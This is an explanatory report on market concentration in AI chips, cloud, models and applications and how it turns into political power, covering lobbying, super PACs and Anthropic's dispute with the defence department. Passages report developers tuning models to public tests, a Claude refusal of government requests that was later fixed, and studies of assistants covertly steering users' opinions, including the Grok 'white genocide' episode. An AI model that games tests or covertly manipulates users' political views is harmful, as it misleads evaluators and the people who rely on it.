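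There are no good market-share figures for the AI part of the cloud market. It may be less concentrated than the cloud market as a whole, because newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are strongest there. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) reports that these "neoclouds" had 5 per cent of the whole market early in 2026 and a substantially larger share of its AI segments.

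Ownership of AI chips is concentrated and has become more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about five million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The estimate misses some owners, so the true shares may be a little lower.

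Chip ownership and cloud revenue measure different things. Meta owns many chips but uses most of them itself, so it hardly appears in the cloud figures. The cloud shares are more relevant to a hospital looking for a supplier. The ownership shares better indicate who could decide to put a huge amount of computing power into one project.

### Frontier models

Market share for models could be measured by revenue, users or the amount of text processed, and these could produce quite different rankings. Revenue is particularly misleading because many customers buy a model through a cloud company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that OpenAI used to receive only 20 per cent of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, and has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026. Customers who use the models there therefore add nothing to OpenAI's sales. When a company runs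 an open-weight model on its own computers, there may be no sale to count.

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares the capability of AI models by combining the results of more than 50 tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 successive leaders from then until June 2026, which typically led for about seven weeks.

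This is good evidence of fast progress but overstates how often one company overtook another, because OpenAI often replaced its own model in the lead. In Epoch AI's later list of record-setting models, the lead passed between companies only nine times over the same period. OpenAI was ahead for about 80 per cent of those days, including three unbroken runs of roughly six or seven months. Some of the changes were also tiny. Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 by less than one point, well within the margin of error, and GPT-5.5 Pro stayed ahead in another version of the index.

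The same list shows how far behind the other developers are. The table gives each company's best score among models released up to 2 August 2026. The last column gives the month in which a leading model first exceeded that score.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Leaders passed this score in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.7 | – |
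| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 157.3 | March 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max (August 2026) | 156.4 | March 2026 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 154.6 | December 2025 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | 154.3 | December 2025 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 153.9 | December 2025 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | 142.5 | December 2024 |

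Chinese companies are serious competitors on this measure. Two of them had released models that scored higher than any of Google's, although the differences were within the margin of error. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that no Chinese model has ever led. Europe is much further behind. Mistral's model matched what OpenAI had achieved about 16 months earlier.

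### Free models and falling prices

Open-weight models put pressure on the leaders because a customer unhappy with OpenAI's price or terms can run one instead. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, its researchers counted back to the last date when no leading model was significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

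That method favours the open-weight models, since they count as having caught up even when their scores are slightly lower. If they had to match the score outright, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI also thinks the estimate may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

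A four-month lag behind the leading models hardly matters to a newsroom that wants interviews transcribed, but it could matter a lot to a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest model. Most uses of AI are probably closer to the newsroom's, so open-weight models meaningfully limit what the leading companies can charge.

The price of using an AI model of a given quality has fallen sharply. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text, such as part of a word). In July 2024 it charged 15 cents for the same amount of input to GPT-4o mini, which has almost exactly the same score on Epoch AI's index. The price had fallen 200-fold in 16 months. The best model available at any given time can still be expensive.

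The fall in AI prices is evidence of competition, because monopolists don't usually cut their prices like this. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because better chips and more efficient models would have lowered costs anyway, and investors have been covering developers' losses. If some developers ran out of money, the survivors might be able to raise prices again.

### Applications

Applications are probably the least concentrated layer, but market shares for the layer as a whole wouldn't mean much, because a tool for lawyers doesn't compete with a customer-service assistant. Asking how much each product depends on a particular model is more useful.

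Companies that build applications on other developers' models can lose access to those models. In 2026, OpenAI announced that its models would no longer be available from November in Cursor, a popular tool for programmers. OpenAI did so because it couldn't be sure that Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which had bought Cursor's parent for $60 billion, would respect its contract. Cursor can still offer other developers' models, so rivalry among model developers gives application companies some protection, even when it doesn't reduce concentration in chips and data centres.

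### Why the industry tends towards a few large firms

Training a frontier model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose training costs $1 billion and running the model costs $20 a year for each user. A company with 10 million users would spend $120 per user in the first year, while one with 100 million would spend $30, so the larger company could charge a price that would bankrupt the smaller one.

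In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several can. They expected intense competition among less capable models. In their 2025 *Economic Policy* article, *Concentrating Intelligence*, they described fierce competition among the leading developers too, but still expected economies of scale to favour concentration later.

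So far the market has supported several frontier developers, and larger companies have less of an advantage than the example suggests. A company with ten times as many users needs roughly ten times as many chips to serve them, which isn't true of ordinary software. A model also goes out of date within months, which leaves little time to spread the cost of training it. But having to pay for training repeatedly rules out companies without very patient investors.

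Chips and electricity are scarce as well as expensive. A developer with plenty of money may still have to wait for chips, and connecting a new data centre to the grid can take years. Companies that owned data centres before the boom had a head start. According to a Bloomberg report that Kirkwood quotes, Nvidia has acknowledged that it allocates chips to the customers most likely to use them quickly. This is a sensible way to keep chips from sitting unused, but it favours companies whose data centres are ready.

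Users also provide data. When someone corrects a chatbot or asks it to try again, the developer can use that feedback to train its next model. A better model then attracts more users. This "data flywheel" may also weaken rivals. Vipra and Korinek cite a report that traffic to Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by 14 per cent in March 2023 as people turned to ChatGPT. Exchanges that every developer could have read on the forum are then available only to OpenAI.

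*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market with this kind of flywheel to find how strong the flywheel must be to turn a group of competitors into a monopoly. A simulation can show that this is possible, but not whether the real flywheel is strong enough. Evidence from actual models suggests it isn't yet. Anthropic took the lead in 2024 with far fewer users than OpenAI. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded in 2025, released a model in July 2026 that scored about as well as the leading models of the previous autumn. It had raised $2 billion by then, so money was a bigger barrier than user data.

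Google and Microsoft can also reach customers by adding AI to products people already use. This must help, but ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot without an operating system or an office suite behind it, and Meta still trails the leaders despite its billions of users.

### Cloud companies as investors

Investment also connects the layers. In January 2025, FTC staff reported on three partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. Much of this money came back to them, because the agreements typically required the developer to spend a large part of it on the investor's cloud services.

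*FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025) reports that, besides a customer, the partnerships gave the investors, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to be an exclusive supplier. FTC staff thought the partnerships could make it harder for other companies to obtain computing power and engineers, and more expensive for the developers to change supplier. The partnerships also gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get. Google, for example, was investing in a developer whose models competed directly with its own Gemini models.

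Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned that such partnerships could deprive start-ups of things they need. In Ferguson (2025), *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, her colleagues Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak supported only part of the report and emphasised what AI could do for innovation and growth. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair a few days later.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that firms that control critical inputs might withhold them from competitors, that established companies might use their position to limit customers' choice of AI services, and that partnerships might make both problems worse. But when the CMA reviewed the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships individually, it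 decided that none qualified for a full merger investigation.

The largest developers have become less dependent since then. OpenAI now rents computers from several of Microsoft's competitors, and Anthropic has had three competing cloud companies as investors since Microsoft joined Amazon and Google in November 2025. Anthropic and xAI have themselves joined the ten largest cloud providers. A smaller developer with one investor would find it harder to bargain.

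Nvidia has also become an important source of funding. It has invested in AI companies and cloud providers that buy its chips, and has guaranteed some data-centre projects that use its equipment. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats capital as a separate layer, alongside hardware and models, which makes sense if the chip supplier also helps decide who can afford the chips. Critics say Nvidia's "circular" deals with its customers make it hard to tell how much demand is real. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, was looking into Nvidia's accounting.

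### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face runs the most popular website for sharing open-weight models. It hosts more than three million of them, and 18 million developers use it. The purchase hasn't been completed. In December Nvidia still expected to finish it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

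The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index can't be used to assess the deal, because Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face distributes models, so the deal wouldn't change anyone's share of either market. The 2023 merger guidelines include a separate test for this situation, based on whether the merged company could limit its rivals' access to something they need to compete.

Justice Department officials have been asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry is part of a wider antitrust investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. It may not lead to any action, and an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

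Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and that nobody will need Nvidia's to use it. Nvidia could keep that promise and still gain an advantage. The Indian Express mentions commenters who suggest that Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. Other chip companies also use Hugging Face to test and improve their products, and may be less willing to do so on a site that their main competitor owns.

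Nvidia probably couldn't make the models disappear, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can put it on another website if its licence allows. But most developers use whichever site is most convenient, so controlling that site is valuable even when alternatives exist.

### How models can compete while chips and cloud stay concentrated

If five companies offer similar models, each has to keep its price close to its costs, which are largely for computing power. The companies that own scarce chips and data centres can charge all five for using them. Competition among developers may even increase what chip and cloud companies earn, because every developer has to train a new model every few months to keep up.

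Free models also make it hard for developers to charge much for their own models, but people still need chips to run the free ones. This gives Nvidia a good reason to support open-weight AI and may explain part of Hugging Face's appeal.

When Claude overtakes GPT, a different company is ahead, but it still needs chips from Nvidia or Google and data centres that belong mostly to the same few owners. The rivalry should reassure people who worry about what chatbots may say, since no single developer decides that for everyone, but it is less reassuring to people who worry about who could refuse to supply the whole industry.

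Concentration in chips and cloud computing also has limits. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with one another for developers' business, Google's chips are an alternative to Nvidia's, and neoclouds are growing. A chip shortage also gives suppliers power that they may lose when it ends.

### Could AI research done by AI make a lead last?

The leading company has usually lost its lead within months. Some researchers expect leads to last longer once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on, in what he called an "intelligence explosion".

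If AI models could do AI research, the company with the best model would also have the best researchers, in as many copies as it could run. These models would find improvements sooner than a rival's models, and those improvements would make the next model better at research.

Faster progress widens the gap between what the leader's and follower's systems can do, though it doesn't necessarily lengthen the lead in months. If two companies follow exactly the same path, with one four months behind, the follower gets every acceleration four months after the leader and stays four months behind. If research ability doubles every eight months, a four-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable. If research ability comes to double every month, the same lead makes the leader 16 times as capable. The leader might be able to do a lot with that advantage before its rival caught up.

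To keep its lead, the leading AI developer would have to pull away from its rivals or slow them down. It could spend its extra profits on chips that others couldn't buy. It could also keep its best models to itself, so rivals couldn't train on their output. Researchers now take ideas with them when they change jobs, but fewer ideas would spread this way if AI systems generated most of them.

An important objection is that research needs experiments, which need chips, so a million AI researchers won't achieve much if most of them are waiting for a computer. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four AI developers. In one version of their analysis, more researchers could largely make up for a lack of computing power, but in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they couldn't. The evidence doesn't yet settle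 which is right.

Even if chips turn out to be the limit, no developer is close to having most of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half, though their share is growing. Owning chips also doesn't guarantee a lead. Google has more AI computing power than anyone, but it was ahead on Epoch AI's index for only 39 days between February 2024 and June 2026, possibly because it uses many of its chips for other things or rents them out.

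Recent progress gives the argument little support. Developers have used their own models for more and more of their programming, but the top score on the index has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index wasn't designed to measure the speed of research, so research could still have sped up somewhat. The open-weight lag has grown, as the argument predicts, but only from three months to four, and the two estimates cover very different periods. The argument would look much stronger if the lag grew to eight or twelve months while AI took over more of the research.

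## How can AI companies' market power become political power?

AI companies can turn a strong market position into political power by spending on lobbying and elections, shaping the rules they work under, supplying something a government can't easily replace, or influencing what people learn from their products. In the United States in 2026, the industry's money bought plenty of attention, but many of the largest donors wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and it still hadn't done so. The government also punished one developer for refusing its terms.

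### Lobbying

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small stakes. Suppose a law would cost five companies $200 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. The public would gain twice what the companies lost, but each company would have a good reason to hire lobbyists and hardly any member of the public would. A concentrated industry therefore has a political advantage even if it isn't making monopoly profits.

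AI companies are lobbying more. According to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the American watchdog group POGO, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gets only $5.79 million by adding up the companies' filings, and attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company.

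These are small sums for such companies. Nvidia, which was worth about $6 trillion, reported $2.15 million for the quarter. Either influence is very cheap or lobbying achieves less than people assume, and the spending totals don't show which. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a declared expense doesn't show that any decision changed. Filings can list a bill without indicating whether the company supported or opposed it. The companies may also have spent more because they felt threatened, since members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI.

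### Two networks on opposing sides

The AI industry paid for two networks of super PACs in the 2026 midterms. These American political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light federal rules in place of state ones. Public First, founded a few months later by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, supports stricter rules. One technology lobbyist told Fortune (2026) that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for AI laws.

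The results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the November vote. Public First supplied its own spending figure.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
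| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| An expensive defeat | $4.1 million for Darline Graham, South Carolina | $15 million for Alex Bores, New York |

Anthropic's role is more complicated than the table suggests. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the company supplied half of the $80 million that Public First had raised. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

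In the elections, the network that wanted stricter AI rules spent slightly more than the other network, which contradicts the claim one AI safety group's head made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". A stronger complaint is that both networks promote AI and draw largely on technology money. Voters who wanted fewer data centres, or less AI altogether, had no backer as large as either network. Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives set up in June with help from union members and safety researchers, was much smaller.

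It's also doubtful how much any of this depended on market concentration. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Musk owns an AI company, but he has many other reasons to care who governs.

### Did the money change who won?

Leading the Future's candidates won far more often than Public First's, but many of them were in safe seats, so the win rate doesn't show how much the spending affected the results. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated from federal records that just 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

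The money had a better chance of affecting primaries, because voters can't simply choose by party and often don't know the candidates. The most expensive fight was over Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and lost a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him, so the spending doesn't easily explain his loss.

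Leading the Future and a closely linked committee together spent $4.8 million on Graham in South Carolina, where he lost even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Musk put about $224 million into Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Two legislators behind state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress.

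The better argument for the money's influence is that it frightens people who are never attacked. Fairshake pioneered this method by building a huge fund and punishing a few opponents to deter others. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill, and no record of spending would show it. But the attack on Bores also mobilised safety advocates, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. Politicians in 2026 also had reason to fear looking friendly to the industry, since two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

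The advertisements said little about AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. An ad from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah for fighting MAGA, Trump's movement. An ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican the same network supported, called him a "MAGA warrior". This may be good tactics, but it means that both men knew what their donors wanted on AI without having instructions from their voters.

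### What access is worth

There is good experimental evidence that donations buy access. In a 2016 study by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local campaign donors. It told randomly chosen offices that these people were donors, and described them to the rest only as constituents. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors.

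Access to politicians doesn't guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became Florida's governor-elect, but he then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Public First had also advertised for him, citing his apparent opposition to a federal override, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). McAdams, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, also called for federal guardrails after winning.

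Political access helps more with stopping a law than with passing one. A federal bill has to pass both chambers of Congress, usually with 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can still veto it. A company that wants to block a bill needs only a few well-placed allies. But the same obstacles protect state laws, because overriding them also takes an act of Congress. Opponents of regulation in the industry can therefore block federal rules fairly easily but may still fail to get rid of California's.

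### When is a favourable rule a captured one?

After the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, people who wanted to override those laws turned to the President. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that Leading the Future's nonprofit arm urged Congress to adopt the framework. Congress was still debating whether to override state laws at the time of the elections.

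The fact that companies liked a policy is not enough to call it regulatory capture. The scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard in 2013, under which a critic should say what the public interest required, show that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately brought this about.

The campaign for a federal override clearly meets the effort part of the last condition. Whether the override would harm the public depends on what Congress put in place of the state laws. Companies reasonably complain about having to follow 50 different sets of rules, which would be harder for a start-up than for Google. A national law as strict as California's would resolve that complaint, and a company that wanted only consistency should accept it. A company that supported the override but opposed every strict replacement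 would show that it mainly wanted weaker rules.

New York's law is a more useful test because its text changed. Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, covered AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the version that the legislature passed required these companies to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and avoid unreasonable risks of mass casualties. The industry fought the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes. These reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

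The fines were reduced after industry pressure, which is better evidence of the industry's influence than any total for lobbying spending. The reduction may matter less than it seems, since OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and could have paid the original fines too. Having to report incidents also embarrasses a company, whatever the fine.

Support for regulation can also be self-serving. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic was already doing this, so the law required little new work from it while placing the same requirement on its rivals. But most of the duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law doesn't protect Anthropic from start-ups. A rule that burdened small newcomers as heavily as Anthropic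 would deserve more suspicion.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is harder to judge. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Civil society groups also support independent audits, which they ranked second among their priorities in 2025. The accord would start to look like capture if officials or companies used it as a reason to reject legally required audits.

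This doesn't show that the whole government was on the companies' side, since the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas that autumn about safety incidents and privacy. According to Infobae, OpenAI's lobbying also included discussion of antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Developers may need this protection to warn one another about a dangerous flaw. But a loosely written exemption could also let them coordinate on prices or on which products to delay, so that a safety measure would increase their market power.

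Companies can influence rules without asking for anything, because they know more about the technology than officials do. A regulator that has to ask a developer which tests are possible, for example, will tend to end up with tests the developer can pass. Kevin Wei and his colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on regulatory capture, and 15 of them described companies setting the agenda as a way capture could happen. These are the experts' opinions, and the paper didn't measure how often agenda-setting worked.

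### When a government depends on its supplier

A supplier has power over a customer, even a state, if losing the supplier would hurt the customer and the customer can't quickly replace it. In September 2025 Microsoft enforced its own terms against a military by switching off some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. A supplier with competitors can inconvenience a government but seldom stop it, because the government can switch to another supplier.

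Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department is the best documented case. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*.

The two sides had worked together well. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The department used Claude Gov, a special version of the model, under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

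In the autumn of 2025, while discussing the use of Claude on a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, a senior defence official, exchanged draft clauses by email from December. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

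On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government direct private companies for national defence.

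Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March he made formal designations under two laws. Meanwhile his department kept negotiating and told Anthropic that they were "very close".

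Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation challenged there. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In August, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully, and she was scathing about its evidence. Its case relied on a single four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government first argued that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, then backed away from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining justification was that officials didn't trust a company that criticised them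 in the press.

The September ruling in Washington depended on a few words in the other law, which covers anyone who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took manipulation to include openly arranging how a product works, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The ruling left other federal agencies free to use Claude. In its petition of 13 October, Anthropic argued that the majority's reading turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* reports that on 18 November the government asked the full court not to rehear the case.

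### Who was coercing whom?

Anthropic did try to set terms for a state. Writing for a think tank close to Trump's movement, Thayer (2026) makes the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a military can't base its plans on an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This worry is reasonable, because a general who discovers during an operation that a tool won't do something has a serious problem, whatever the supplier's reasons.

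But the facts in Lin's order make "veto" sound too strong. The two limits on Claude Gov were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used the model. A refusal built into the model would have been different, and the government could cite one example. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which wasn't using Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

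The department could also have bought from another company, as Lin said it was free to do. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used security law instead. Only a state can forbid other firms to deal with a company on unrelated matters, which goes beyond a customer's decision not to buy from it.

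Competition among developers helped the government here, because Hegseth could threaten Anthropic only if he had other suppliers. A more concentrated market would have strengthened the company's position. People who fear corporate power will find this limit on a company reassuring, but it also means that a principled developer is easy to replace with a less principled one. Neither side had much democratic authority for its view. Without clear laws, a chief executive and a cabinet secretary were negotiating by email over when the military may use autonomous weapons or analyse Americans' data with AI. Congress could decide those questions.

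### Assistants and political opinion

People increasingly ask AI assistants about politics, so whoever trains a popular assistant could in principle influence millions of them. Suppose 30 per cent of voters used one assistant, and it persuaded one in 100 of them to switch from one candidate to the other. That is 0.3 per cent of all voters, but it would move the gap between the candidates by 0.6 points, because each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. That would be enough to decide a very close election.

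Experiments suggest that this much persuasion is possible. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and his colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They reported in *Nature* in December 2025 that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. These were changes in stated preference, and far fewer people would change their vote.

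Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues tested what makes a model persuasive. In experiments published in *Science* the same month, 76,977 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and giving it the right instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The models persuaded people mostly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

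A model's owner controls its training and instructions. But in the same research, a small open-weight model trained to persuade did about as well as a leading commercial one, so the power to persuade is less closely tied to market power. A campaign or a foreign government could produce its own persuasive model. The large companies' main advantage is that people already use and trust their assistants.

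None of this shows what the owners intend. The researchers chose the side, told the model to argue for it, and paid people to take part, whereas someone who asks an assistant how to register to vote hasn't agreed to a debate. A 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues comes closer to how hidden influence might work. They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that had been set up, without their knowledge, to favour one answer. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

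The clearest real case is probably Grok, the assistant made by Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. The episode showed that a few lines of text can make an assistant send a political message to all its users at once. Users noticed very quickly, which suggests that crude manipulation is hard to hide. An assistant that left out certain facts could go undetected for much longer, and people who use only one assistant would have nothing to compare it with.

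### When the government gives the orders

A government that commands AI companies could use all of these methods. It could use the companies' models for surveillance and their assistants for persuasion, and it would also have police and prosecutors, which companies lack. China already requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" language models. A buyer may want accurate answers, but the order also gives officials a way to press developers over political content. Developers may find it simpler to sell everybody the same model, so this pressure could affect other customers too.

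Some of the money that looks like corporate influence may be a response to this kind of pressure. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes AI companies' donations to Trump's inauguration as investments that produced returns, but it also says that Trump turned his fundraising into an open invitation to bribery. Companies that depend on government approval for exports, mergers and contracts might pay to avoid trouble as much as to gain favours. When Leading the Future hired a Democratic operative in 2025, a person familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face" and warned that the White House had noticed. The warning suggests that the group's donors did not control the government.

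Companies can still resist, as Anthropic did, and the courts gave it at least a partial victory. But Anthropic had many other customers and money for lawyers. A smaller developer that sold mainly to the government would probably have signed.

Campaigns against Big Tech tend to miss this danger. The People's AI Action Plan describes lobbyists writing the rules and a government that goes along with them. Pollsters who ask whether technology companies have too much power don't ask whether the President has too much power over those companies. Even if campaigners freed Washington from the industry's influence, the next administration could still use the Defense Production Act and the blacklisting laws. Thayer, by contrast, focuses on what the military must be able to demand from a supplier and says much less about who could refuse an abusive demand. The AI Now Institute does distrust the federal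 government, but mainly as a careless user of AI and a partner of the companies. The Pro-Human AI Declaration comes closest to covering both dangers, because its demand for democratic authority applies to governments as well as companies.

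## Could automation weaken the public's hold over those in power?

Automation could weaken the public's hold over those in power if AI replaced so much human work that governments and companies could manage without most people. Nothing close to that had happened by 2026. Evidence from oil-rich countries suggests that a dictatorship funded by AI income would be less likely to become a democracy, but it doesn't show that an established democracy would stop being one.

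The argument goes like this:

1. Rulers and owners have needed large numbers of people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. This need gave people leverage, because they could strike, avoid taxes or refuse to fight.
3. AI may become able to do most of this work more cheaply than people can.
4. People would then lose most of their leverage.
5. Without leverage, people would keep their rights and incomes only as long as those in power chose to respect them.

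Nobody has to plot against the public for this to happen, although a group that did want to seize power would find it easier.

### An invented state and its taxes

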